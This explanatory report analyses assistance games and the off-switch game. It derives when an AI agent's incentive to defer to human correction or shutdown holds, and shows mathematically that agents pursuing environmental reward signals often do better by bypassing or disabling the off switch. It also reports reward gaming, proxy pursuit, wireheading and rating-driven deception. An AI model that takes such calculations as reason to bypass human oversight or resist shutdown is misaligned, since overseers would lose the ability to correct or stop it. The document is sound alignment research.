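# Assistance games and deference in agents rewarded by their environment

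## How assistance games give a machine a reason to defer

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. The two share a single payoff, the person's, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to work it out from what the person does. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the model in 2016 and used it to argue that such a machine has a reason to defer to people by letting them correct it or switch it off. An agent defers when it leaves a decision to a person even though it could have bypassed them.

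Many agents instead have a fixed objective set by their designers, often based on measurements of the world, such as whether a program passes its tests, a sensor reads the right temperature, or a trading account makes a profit. Whether such an agent has any reason to defer depends on the assumptions of the Berkeley argument, which are easiest to see in the mathematics.

### One reward, two players

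The model builds on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. A reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and it defines what counts as doing well. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's next action based on what it has observed so far. A Markov decision process describes a task by its possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and the reward for each step. Solving one means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for slightly less.

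In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent has the reward function from the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives it instead to a second player, a person. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule for how the next state depends on both players' actions. It also has a set of possible goal parameters, written θ, and each value of θ picks out one reward function the person might have. The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees θ. From then on, both players see the state, act, observe each other's actions, and receive the same reward, R(state, person's action, agent's action; θ).

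Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) takes its name from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. If an agent inferred from someone's morning behaviour that they wanted coffee, and adopted that reward as its own, it would get coffee for itself. In CIRL, however, the agent is rewarded when the person gets coffee. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, interviewed on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, described CIRL as the simplest case of a wider family, known as assistance games.

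A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together earn the most expected reward. Because the players share the same reward, the person gains by teaching and the agent gains by learning, even though the reward doesn't explicitly include teaching or learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the agent's behaviour depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, which already captures everything useful from the game's history.

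They illustrate this with an example about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the agent watches, and then the agent makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the person makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. If the agent sees two staples, θ must lie between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 75 on average and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the agent makes staples. If it had seen nothing, the average would have stayed at 1/2 and ninety of either kind would have been worth 45, so it would have made the mixed batch.

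In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) sum up the design in three principles from Stuart Russell, one of the Berkeley group. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

### The off-switch game

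An agent with a fixed objective has an obvious reason to avoid the off switch. In Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". To find out when an assistance game removes that reason, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, cut the game down to a single decision. The agent has one candidate action in mind. The action would be worth U to the person, where U may be positive or negative. The person knows U. The agent has only a belief about it, in the form of a probability distribution. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait, in which case the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. These are the payoffs, which both players receive:

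| Agent's move | Person switches it off | Person lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the person | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The model lets the agent choose whether the off switch works. Hadfield-Menell explained on AXRP that the aim was to study the incentive to bypass oversight, so the agent's options have to include bypassing it. The option "act at once" covers disabling the switch and every other way of bypassing the person.

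Write π(U) for the probability that the person lets the action go ahead when it is worth U, and E for the agent's expectation. The deference incentive, Δ, is then

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}.

The first term is what waiting is worth. The second is the better of the two moves that leave the person out. The same quantity can take another form:

Δ = min{E[−U·(1 − π(U))], E[U·π(U)]}.

The first entry is what the agent gains by waiting rather than acting at once, and the second is what it gains by waiting rather than switching itself off. The smaller gain counts because, if the agent didn't wait, it would take the better of those two alternatives.

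Theorem 1 of the paper assumes a rational person, who lets the action go ahead exactly when U is zero or more. With such a person, Δ is never negative. If the agent also gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, Δ is positive, and waiting is the agent's only best move.

The proof has two cases. If the action is good for the person, waiting and acting lead to the same result, which is better than switching off. If the action is bad, waiting and switching off both lead to zero, which is better than acting. Waiting is never worse than either alternative, so it cannot be worse on average, and an agent that thinks both cases are possible expects it to be better than each.

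Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits for a rational person to decide, the person allows the action in the good case and switches the agent off in the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The gain from waiting is therefore Δ = 7 − 1 = 6, which equals the expected loss the person prevents, 0.3 × 20.

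The agent has a reason to defer even without serious doubts, though the incentive shrinks as its confidence grows. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives numbers for an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. If the value of the booking is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, booking at once has an expected value of 10 and asking her first has one of 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure she would like the hotel, the expected values are 40 and 40.5. Rob should still ask, but the gain is only 0.5, so a small disadvantage to asking would cancel it.

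Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to an older result about free information, and Neth sets out the version that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. A decision-maker can choose now or first learn, for free, which of several mutually exclusive facts E holds. The expected value of learning first is Σ Pr(E)·max E[payoff | E], with the maximum taken over the available actions. This is never less than the expected value of choosing now, max E[payoff], because a decision-maker who learns nothing useful can still make the original choice. In the off-switch game, the free information is the sign of U, which the person's answer reveals.

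Neth doubts that real machines will meet the premises of Good's theorem. The agent must maximise expected utility, and it must be certain that it will revise its beliefs by the rules of conditional probability. Exact revision is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, and an agent that suspects it may revise wrongly can sometimes do better by refusing free information. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may also refuse it, because the evidence might mislead it. These are sound objections to the claim that an agent will always accept free information, but they leave open how often an agent that reasons roughly as the theorem requires would refuse it.

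### When the agent is certain and when the person errs

Doubt about U does real work in the theorem. Take it away by supposing that the agent is certain of U, whether rightly or wrongly. The incentive becomes

Δ = −U·(1 − π(U)) if U ≥ 0, and Δ = U·π(U) if U < 0.

(The printed paper has these two cases the wrong way round.) Neither expression can be greater than zero. An agent that is certain the action is worth 10, and thinks the person will approve it nine times in ten, expects to lose 1 by waiting. Δ is zero only when the person is sure to choose correctly, and the agent is then indifferent about waiting. So when an agent is certain of the action's value, waiting is optimal only if the person is rational, which is Corollary 1 of the off-switch paper.

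Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reach the same conclusions in a version where the agent learns the person's utility from a set of stated preferences. Deferring to an error-prone person is never the best choice for an agent that is certain of that person's utility. With a penalty for communication, this holds even when the person is perfectly rational. In 1,000 simulations where the agent learned from 30 noisy preferences, the agent that kept only its single best estimate of the utility, as a standard neural network would, never deferred.

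People do make mistakes, and the two-outcome example shows how many mistakes the argument can bear. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of waiting for any belief and any pattern of error. It is the expected gain from good actions that the person approves, less the expected loss from bad actions that the person approves by mistake. If the person judges correctly with probability p in both cases, waiting is worth

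0.7 × 10 × p − 0.3 × 20 × (1 − p) = 13p − 6.

Acting at once is still worth 1, so waiting is better when p is above 7/13, or about 54%. If the person is right 90% of the time, waiting is worth 5.7. At 50%, which is no better than chance, waiting is worth only 0.5, so the agent does better to act at once.

However, high accuracy alone doesn't make waiting better than acting. In this example, a person who approves everything is right 70% of the time, well above the threshold, but waiting is worth exactly 1, the same as acting. The person's approval doesn't depend on U, so the agent learns nothing from it and the person prevents no losses. A person who refuses everything is worse for the agent, because waiting is then worth 0.

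Listening to a person also differs from deferring to one. Suppose p is 52%. If the agent could hear the answer and then choose for itself, the answer would be too weak to change its choice, so it would act either way and still expect 1. If it has to follow the answer, it expects only 0.76. Handing over the decision can lower an ideal agent's expected payoff, which free information never does. Neth makes the general point that when signals can mislead, an agent may value information without having reason to defer. With a rational person, listening and deferring give the same result, which is why Theorem 1 could rely on the fact that free information never lowers the expected payoff.

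Theorem 2 gives a formula for this trade-off under particular assumptions. The agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The person is "noisily rational", which means that errors happen mostly when little is at stake: the probability of approval is π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β = 0 stands for a perfect chooser and a very large β for a coin toss. Then

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(correction).

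The product after the minus sign is the agent's expected loss from random interruptions, such as those lightning might cause. A correction is any case in which the person overrides the agent's best guess, by switching it off when μ is positive or letting it go ahead when μ is negative. The size of μ is the agent's expected loss per correction when corrections are unrelated to U. The term before the minus sign is the benefit of allowing corrections, and it has two factors. The first, σ², is the agent's uncertainty about U. The second is the average of π′, the slope of the approval curve, which shows how much likelier approval becomes as U rises. This average roughly measures how closely the person's choices follow the stakes. Waiting is worthwhile only if both factors are above zero. If the agent is certain about U or the person's choices don't depend on it, only the expected loss remains.

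The two-outcome belief has mean 1 and variance 189. A normal belief with the same mean and variance gives a Δ of about 5.0 for a perfectly rational person and −0.5 for a person who decides by coin toss. The 5.0 is below the 6 of the original example because the distribution has a different shape. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer an everyday case near the bottom of that range, a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the toddler's reach.

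A designer can raise Δ, and so get more deference, by making the agent more doubtful than its evidence warrants, but this makes the agent less useful. In the off-switch paper's simulations, the value of the game to the person peaked when the agent's uncertainty matched what the evidence supported, and excess doubt reduced that value more sharply when the agent had more actions to choose from.

### Why uncertainty alone changes nothing

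For an agent that maximises expected reward, caution depends on whether the agent can still learn something about the reward, and uncertainty alone does not make it cautious.

Suppose that nothing the agent will ever observe depends on θ. Its policy is a rule from observations to actions, so the policy cannot vary with θ either. The expected total reward of any policy is an average over θ of a sum of rewards, and an average of sums equals a sum of averages:

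E[Σ γᵗ·R(sₜ, aₜ; θ)] = E[Σ γᵗ·R̄(sₜ, aₜ)],

where γ is the discount on later rewards, s and a are the state and action at step t, and R̄ is the reward averaged over the agent's belief about θ. The two sides agree for every policy, so the same policy is best on both. An agent with a hundred hypotheses about what people want behaves exactly like an agent that is certain people want the average of the hundred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for the stage of their game in which the agent works without the person: its best policy is the one for the mean θ. The agent that saw two staples acts as if it knew that θ was 1/6.

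The off-switch example shows the same thing if the person leaves the room. The agent still assigns a probability of 0.7 to the good outcome and 0.3 to the bad one. Acting has an expected value of 1 and switching off has a value of 0, so the agent acts, just as it would if it were certain the action was worth 1. It is still uncertain, but its uncertainty no longer affects its choice. When the person comes back, the agent can plan for one result after a yes and another after a no, which raises the value of the best plan from 1 to 7.

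On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested that an agent that keeps learning from human behaviour must eventually learn all it can from that behaviour, and would then have nothing further to gain from it. Hadfield-Menell replied that people's preferences may drift, in which case there is always more to learn, and that if the designers set up the inference correctly and no uncertainty remains, nobody needs the off switch any more. The second reply is right, but it depends on the designers setting up the inference correctly, because an agent whose prior leaves out something people care about can end up certain but wrong about what they want.

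### The premises

The argument for deference needs four things to be true together.

1. **The agent's payoff is the person's utility.** Both players receive every entry in the payoff table, so a person who stops a harmful action spares the agent a loss as well.

2. **The agent is unsure what that utility is.** It must think it possible that its preferred move is the wrong one. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on the reasons an AI system might have to resist human override, adds that the uncertainty has to be calibrated, since an overconfident agent defers less.

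3. **The person's choice carries information about the utility.** The person has to choose according to U and has to know enough to do so. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a version of the model in which the two players hold different information about the world, even agents that assist perfectly rational people sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown.

4. **No other source supplies that information.** In the off-switch game the agent can learn about U only from the person's decision, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name this as an important limitation: an agent with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

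## What it means for reward to come from the environment

An agent can find out how well it is doing without consulting a person if something measures the results of its actions. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the best-known case for training agents on such measurements.

Silver and Sutton begin with the way chat models learn from people. An expert judges what the agent did, or compares several things it might do, before anyone has seen the consequences. They call this human prejudgement and contrast it with grounded reward, also called environmental reward, which comes from the measured effects of the action in the world. A health assistant could earn reward when the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity improve, a language tutor when its pupil does well in an exam, and a science agent working on global warming when carbon dioxide levels fall.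 We write G for this reward and keep U for what the outcome is worth to the person.

Reward can come from the environment even when a person measures it. Silver and Sutton count a user's report of how a cake tasted or how bad a headache is as grounded, because the ​report follows the consequence. An expert who grades the recipe is judging the cake before anyone has eaten it. In *Reward is Enough*, a lecture on a 2021 paper by Silver, Sutton and two colleagues, a kitchen robot earns reward for cleanliness, and an occasional human inspection decides how clean the kitchen is. The distinction between measuring a consequence and prejudging it is clear enough in these cases, but less so for a joke or a poem, where the reader's reaction is most of the consequence.

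### The argument from a ceiling

Training makes high-scoring actions more frequent. If the score is an expert's opinion, an action that is better than the expert realises gets a low score, and the agent learns to avoid it. Silver and Sutton argue that this kind of prejudgement usually puts a ceiling on what the agent can achieve. They imagine an agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago, which might have used animism to explain a physical problem. Only experiments and their results could have corrected the agent.

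Their main examples of breakthrough agents are DeepMind's AlphaZero and AlphaProof. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and its strategies changed how people play. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

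The argument is sound, though the ceiling is probably higher than existing human knowledge, where Silver and Sutton place it. People can often recognise a good answer, such as a clever proof, that they could never have produced, so human judgement limits an agent to what people can recognise. Both examples also come from fields where a program can check the result exactly and with little computation. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards, but they think that step is now imminent. They also accept that agents acting alone for long periods will, by default, leave people fewer opportunities to intervene.

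### Three questions in one phrase

"Reward from the environment" could mean that a program or sensor computes the reward, that the agent can observe the reward while it works, or that the agent has the reward as its goal. An agent can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. The deference argument depends on what the agent observes and what its goal is, not on what computes the reward.

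This is because the formula for the deference incentive, Δ, contains the agent's belief about U and the person's chance of approving the action at each value of U, but no term for whatever calculates U. In the running example, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Suppose these are scores from a suite of software tests that the person has read and the agent has not. A program now computes the payoff, but waiting for a rational person is still worth 7 and acting at once is still worth 1. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests this reading of a coding task, with the tests as the hidden goal parameter θ.

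Whether the agent can observe its reward makes a large difference. In reinforcement learning, the monitored Markov decision process models cases where a reward exists but the agent may not see it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops receiving rewards, but its task is the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. The agent may also be able to choose whether to observe its reward. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can press a button to turn on monitoring, which lets it see its rewards but incurs a penalty.

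If the agent in the running example could run the tests before acting, it would be certain of U and would gain nothing by waiting. Seeing the score only afterwards comes too late to help with a single decision, but it helps when the decision recurs. Suppose the same choice comes up ten times and U never changes. An agent that sees no scores and asks nobody acts every time and expects 10 × 1 = 10. If it asks a rational person, it expects 10 × 7 = 70, a gain of 60. An agent that sees its scores can simply try the action once and stop if the result is bad:

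0.7 × (10 × 10) + 0.3 × (−20) = 64.

For this agent, asking the person adds only 6, a tenth of what it would add if the agent couldn't see the score. That 6 is the expected loss from learning from its mistakes instead of asking.

One score is enough here because there is only one action and the preference is fixed. The game in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) is harder. After each round, the assistant sees both players' actions and the reward, but it never sees θ, which can change from one round to the next. So it can't work out what any other action would have earned, whereas the person can. An agent can therefore observe its reward at every step and still know less about the goal than the person does.

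The remaining question is whether the reward signal is the agent's goal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the true utility of a situation from the reward the agent receives. In its example, a chess judge awards 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the agent alters its reward sensor so that it always reads 1, the judge's verdict stays the same. This achieves the agent's goal if it wants a high reading, but if it wants the judge's approval, the altered sensor can no longer tell it whether it has succeeded.

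The two designs differ in what the agent tries to maximise. With the *signal as goal*, it tries to maximise G itself. With the *signal as evidence*, it tries to maximise U and treats G as imperfect information about U. Suppose the agent knows that an action will produce a reading of 5, but is as uncertain about the action's worth to the person as in the running example. The person knows that worth and will stop the action if it is bad. If the reading is the goal, acting at once is worth 5 and waiting is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so Δ is −1.5 and the agent does better by bypassing the person. If the reading is evidence, Δ is still +6, even though the sensor, the person and the action are the same.

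The table applies the three questions to five kinds of agent. Its last column describes what the designers set the agent to maximise. Whether a trained network pursues its reward is a separate, empirical question.

| Agent | What computes the reward? | Can the agent see it while acting? | Goal or evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go program | The rules of the game | Yes, it can score any finished game | Goal |
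| Coding agent with unit tests | A program that runs the tests | Partly: it can run the tests it has, but not hidden ones | Goal |
| Fitness assistant with a wearable | A formula over sensor readings | Yes, after a delay | Usually goal; evidence if the designers make the user's health the goal |
| Chat model with human ratings | A rater, or a model that predicts ratings | No, the rating comes after the answer | Goal |
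| Assistant with a simulated user | A program that compares the result with the user's goal | No | Goal, which the assistant has to infer from the user's actions |

The last two rows show that whether the deference argument fits an agent depends little on what computes its reward. The chat model gets its reward from people, but its goal is their rating, which can differ from their benefit. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that raters can mistake unhelpful answers for helpful ones, so training on ratings can encourage deception. They add that aiming for a high rating on a single reply discourages clarifying questions. The assistant with a simulated user gets its reward from a program, but its payoff is the simulated user's utility and it cannot see the user's goal, so it is in the situation that the deference argument describes.

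### The gap between G and U

Even when no person judges the agent's actions, people decide what to measure. Silver and Sutton list dozens of candidate signals, including profit, exam results, likes, energy consumption and error rates, and someone has to choose and weigh them. *Echo* (2026), a paper on learning from the use of deployed agents, notes that when an agent changes something in an open-ended setting such as a digital workspace, no automatic mechanism can determine whether the change met the true objective.

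If G and U are in the same units, then

U = G + V,

where V is everything the person cares about that the signal leaves out. Better instruments reduce the error in G and leave V as it was. Suppose a fitness assistant compares two training plans. The hard plan would raise the user's fitness score by 10 but aggravate a knee injury, at a cost to the user of 15. The gentle plan would raise the score by 6 and do no harm. G favours the hard plan, 10 to 6. U favours the gentle one, 6 to −5. The wearable may record every heartbeat correctly and the assistant will still recommend the wrong plan.

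A reward signal can be a poor choice even if nobody interferes with its measurement. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes this problem, where the reward correctly measures the wrong thing, from one where the agent manipulates the measurement. For the first, it proposes specifying the reward better, and for the second, designing the system so that the agent cannot control its own reward signal.

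Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, encountered the gap in practice. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that was rewarded for correct, succinct code that followed good engineering practice. During training, the model began to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments, or to use the terminal and ignore its other tools. Neither habit necessarily makes a program fail. The team watched for such behaviour and added rewards and penalties as needed, including a penalty for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. These changes narrowed the gap only where someone had noticed it. Cursor also found that scores on public coding benchmarks often track real-world usefulness only loosely, partly because the benchmarks mostly check whether code works, while developers also care about readability, speed and cost.

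The gap is wider for some tasks than for others. According to the lecture on *Reward is Enough*, coming up with the right reward function is surprisingly easy under certain circumstances. Go is a likely example, since winning is nearly all anyone wants from a Go program. The designer of an agent that manages someone's health or money would have to anticipate far more. Silver and Sutton propose letting users' feedback adjust the reward over time, though they grant that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

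### How far current systems learn this way

Since 2025 many developers of language models have used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer against a known solution or runs its code against tests. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was an influential early case. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), its developers used fixed rules to reward accuracy and format, and avoided using a neural network as judge because the model might learn to exploit it. *K2-Think* (2025) trained a reasoning model on nearly 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables, and cited lower cost and complexity than training on human preferences. These reasons are more modest than Silver and Sutton's argument about a ceiling. A check against an answer key is also only weakly a consequence from the environment, since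 someone had to know the answer beforehand.

The 2026 reports describe training that mixes environmental reward with other signals. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rules and test cases can handle tasks that are easy to verify, and the model itself judges the rest, following written criteria and a small set of human annotations. This judge is a program, but it assesses the work instead of measuring what the work leads to, so its verdict is closer to prejudgement than to environmental reward. DeepSeek then trained its final model to match the outputs of more than ten specialist models, so environmental reward influenced it indirectly, through the specialists. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 went through separate stages of reinforcement learning for coding, software engineering and human feedback, according to the summary in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*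 (2026).

Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of the two models in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), 12.7% of it on the grader that scores the model's attempts. A single DeepSeek cluster manages hundreds of thousands of isolated computing environments at once, where agents can run code and use tools. Even at this scale, these prepared tasks fall short of the months or years of continuous experience that Silver and Sutton have in mind.

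Both men have since started companies to pursue the idea. Sutton cofounded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion by April 2026, without an established product. Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) says the company aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers general knowledge without large human datasets, much as AlphaZero learned without human games. In September, Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that the company was still recruiting senior researchers.

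## When the agent's goal is the environmental signal itself

If the environmental signal is the agent's goal, the first premise of the deference argument no longer holds. The person still allows or stops an action according to U, but the agent counts its gains and losses in G. The agent that knew its reading would be 5 was the simplest case, because waiting could only lower its score. But most agents don't know their score in advance, and a sensible designer's signal will usually rise and fall with what people want. These agents could still learn something useful from a refusal.

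The two calculations below are original to this report and start from the off-switch game's formula for Δ. The first changes only the agent's goal. The second gives the agent time to learn by trial and error.

### A person who judges by a different standard

Suppose an agent that sets prices for an online shop has profit as its goal and has come up with a new pricing plan. G is the plan's effect on profit, and U is its worth to the owner, who also cares whether customers feel cheated and whether her staff can cope. The agent can introduce the plan at once, drop it, or show it to her and wait. If the agent waits, she allows the plan exactly when U is zero or more. Assume that neither asking her nor bypassing her affects G in itself. The assumption about bypassing her rules out signals that include people's reactions.

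The agent's beliefs about G and U follow a joint normal distribution with means μ_G and μ_U, standard deviations σ_G and σ_U, and correlation ρ. The ratio m = μ_U/σ_U is the number of standard deviations by which the agent's best guess about U exceeds zero, the point at which the owner changes her answer. Φ(m) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below m, and φ(m) is the height of its bell curve at m.

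If the agent waits, it receives G when U is at least zero and nothing otherwise. To find the average, split both quantities into a shared part and a remainder:

U = μ_U + σ_U·Z and G = μ_G + ρ·σ_G·Z + W,

where Z is standard normal and W is independent of Z with mean zero. The owner allows the plan when Z is at least −m, which has probability Φ(m). W averages out to zero whatever she decides. The average of Z, counting it as zero whenever she refuses, is φ(m). Waiting is therefore worth μ_G·Φ(m) + ρ·σ_G·φ(m), and subtracting the better of acting at once and switching off gives

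Δ = μ_G·Φ(m) + ρ·σ_G·φ(m) − max(μ_G, 0).

If both means and both standard deviations are 1, then m is 1, Φ(m) is about 0.841 and φ(m) is about 0.242, so the agent's incentive to wait, Δ, is 0.242ρ − 0.159. The agent waits for the owner only if ρ exceeds about 0.66. At ρ = 1, Δ is 0.083. At ρ = 0.5 it is −0.038, and at ρ = 0 it is −0.159, so the agent bypasses her in both cases.

Waiting for the owner's answer changes the outcome only when she refuses, so the agent's choice depends on how much profit it expects from a plan she would refuse. Before she answers, the agent expects a profit of 1. At ρ = 0.5, a refusal lowers this to about 0.24, so the agent would still rather carry out the plan than drop it. At the threshold, ρ = 0.66, a refusal lowers the expected profit to exactly zero, and at ρ = 1 it lowers it to about −0.53. The agent therefore lets the owner decide only when her refusal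 would convince it that the plan loses money.

Changing the agent's goal in the original game to G multiplies the benefit of allowing corrections by ρ but does not change the expected loss from random interruptions.

The incentive also depends on how likely the owner is to refuse. The next table varies the mean of U, while the agent's belief about profit still has a mean and standard deviation of 1.

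| Mean of U | Chance of refusal | Δ at ρ = 0 | Δ at ρ = 0.5 | Δ at ρ = 1 | Agent waits if ρ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.500 | −0.301 | −0.101 | never |
| 1 | 16% | −0.159 | −0.038 | 0.083 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2% | −0.023 | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.42 |

The agent is most willing to ask when the owner is almost sure to say yes. When she is as likely to refuse as to agree, it bypasses her even if the correlation is perfect. In that row G equals U + 1, so plans fall in the same order whether ranked by profit or by the owner's judgement, but the zero points differ. Any plan with U between −1 and 0 makes money, but she would stop it. A high correlation is therefore not enough for deference, because profit and the owner's judgement must also have the same cutoff for acceptable plans.

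At ρ = 0 the owner's answer carries no information about profit. She may have thought hard about the plan, but to the agent her decision is a random event that blocks 16% of its plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the same situation. If the agent models the person as an ordinary part of the environment, she approves with a fixed probability p, independent of U. Waiting is then worth p times the value of acting, plus (1 − p) times zero. This is never more than the larger of zero and the value of acting, so the agent is at best indifferent to waiting. In their paper this model is a mistake, because the person chooses by U and her decision therefore gives the agent information about its payoff, but the model is correct for an agent whose goal is unrelated to U.

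A negative correlation is worse for the agent than random interruption. If the most profitable plans were usually the ones that cheated customers most, the owner would tend to stop those plans, and at ρ = −1 the agent would expect to lose 0.40 by waiting.

### What happens as the agent learns about its signal

The formula also implies that experience can stop the agent from waiting. With the means at 1, the agent waits only if ρ·σ_G exceeds about 0.66. Suppose experience halves σ_G to 0.5, so that the agent predicts profit twice as precisely, but doesn't change its belief about U. The product then cannot exceed 0.5, so the agent doesn't wait at any correlation. Even at ρ = 1, Δ is −0.038.

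In practice, the agent would also learn something about U from measurements of profit if the two are correlated. If the calculation includes this learning and the measurements leave both means at 1, the agent waits only if the correlation before the measurements was above about 0.97. Even if G and U were the same quantity, Δ would shrink from 0.083 to 0.004. The conclusion is therefore a little weaker when the agent learns consistently from its data, but its direction doesn't change.

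*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) measured the correlation between proxy rewards, which agents were trained to maximise, and the true rewards that the proxies stood for. For each saved version of an agent, it computed the correlation over 30 runs. In three of the four environments tested, the correlation was positive, yet agents still pursued the proxy at the expense of the true reward. The correlation was lower for fully trained agents than for agents early in training, though still high.

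This happens because a correlation holds over a particular range of behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions of some base policy, such as typical human driving. In its traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under that policy, but a policy trained to maximise speed earned less true reward than human drivers did. These correlations are across many states or runs, whereas ρ in the calculation is the agent's belief about a single plan, so the figures don't transfer directly. They do suggest that a correlation measured on ordinary plans will overstate the correlation for an unusual, high-scoring plan, which is the sort people most want to check. An agent that wrongly assumed the ordinary correlation would defer more than its goal warrants, though further training on G would tend to remove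 the mistake.

### Experience as a rival source of information

An agent rewarded by its environment usually acts many times and sees its scores along the way. The scores are an alternative to the person's answer as a source of information, so the fourth premise of the deference argument fails. The second calculation estimates how much reason the agent still has to ask the person. It restores every assumption that the first calculation dropped. G and U are the same, so the person and the agent have the same goal, and only the agent's access to information has changed.

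Suppose a task has 100 steps, and each is worth the same amount g to both the agent and the human, where g is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Trying one step reveals g exactly, and the agent can stop at any time. Later steps count as much as earlier ones, and a bad step does no harm beyond its own negative value.

An agent that knows g continues when g is positive and stops when it is negative, so each step is worth E[max(g, 0)] = Φ(1) + φ(1), or about 1.083. If the agent asks a perfect judge first, all 100 steps have that value, for a total of 108.33. If it doesn't ask, it takes the first step without knowing g, for an expected 1, and the other 99 steps are worth 1.083 each, for a total of 108.25. Asking gains the agent only 0.083, which, as in the earlier example of ten repeated choices, is the expected loss from a bad first step, the only loss the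 judge can prevent.

The gain is so small that the judge has almost no room for error. Let ε be the chance that she gives a wrong verdict, whatever the stakes, and let a refusal shut the agent down for good. A wrong approval costs little, because the agent finds out after one step and stops. A wrong refusal costs the whole task. The incentive to wait is then

Δ = 0.083·(1 − ε) − 108.33·ε,

which is positive only if ε is below about 0.08%. An agent that expects more than one wrong verdict in about 1,300 does better to bypass the judge, try the action and decide for itself.

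With a single step instead of 100, the same agent would tolerate a judge who is wrong up to 7.1% of the time. For a task of N steps the limit is roughly 1/(13N + 1), so it is almost inversely proportional to the length of the task. Neth works out the limit for a single decision in the hotel example. When Rob believes that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, he stops asking once the chance of a misleading answer passes about 1.2%. Rob's limit is below 7.1% because he starts out more confident than the agent in the calculation. The prospect of learning by trial lowers the limit much further, even for an agent that starts out far less sure than Rob.

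The 0.08% figure is most sensitive to two assumptions. The first is that the judge is equally likely to err whether the stakes are high or low. If she is instead noisily rational, so that her mistakes cluster around values of g close to zero, the agent can accept a judge who is wrong about 2% of the time, because it loses little from most of her mistaken refusals. The second is that shutdown is permanent. If a mistaken refusal lasted only one step before somebody reversed it, the limit would go back up to 7.1%. A designer who wants such an agent to accept interruptions therefore has a reason to make them temporary.

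Combining the two calculations makes the condition for deference stricter. Suppose the judge decides by U, each step rewards the agent in G, and all means and standard deviations are still 1. In the one-step game, the agent accepted her refusal when the correlation ρ was above 0.66. Over 100 steps, with a permanent shutdown, ρ must be about 0.99.

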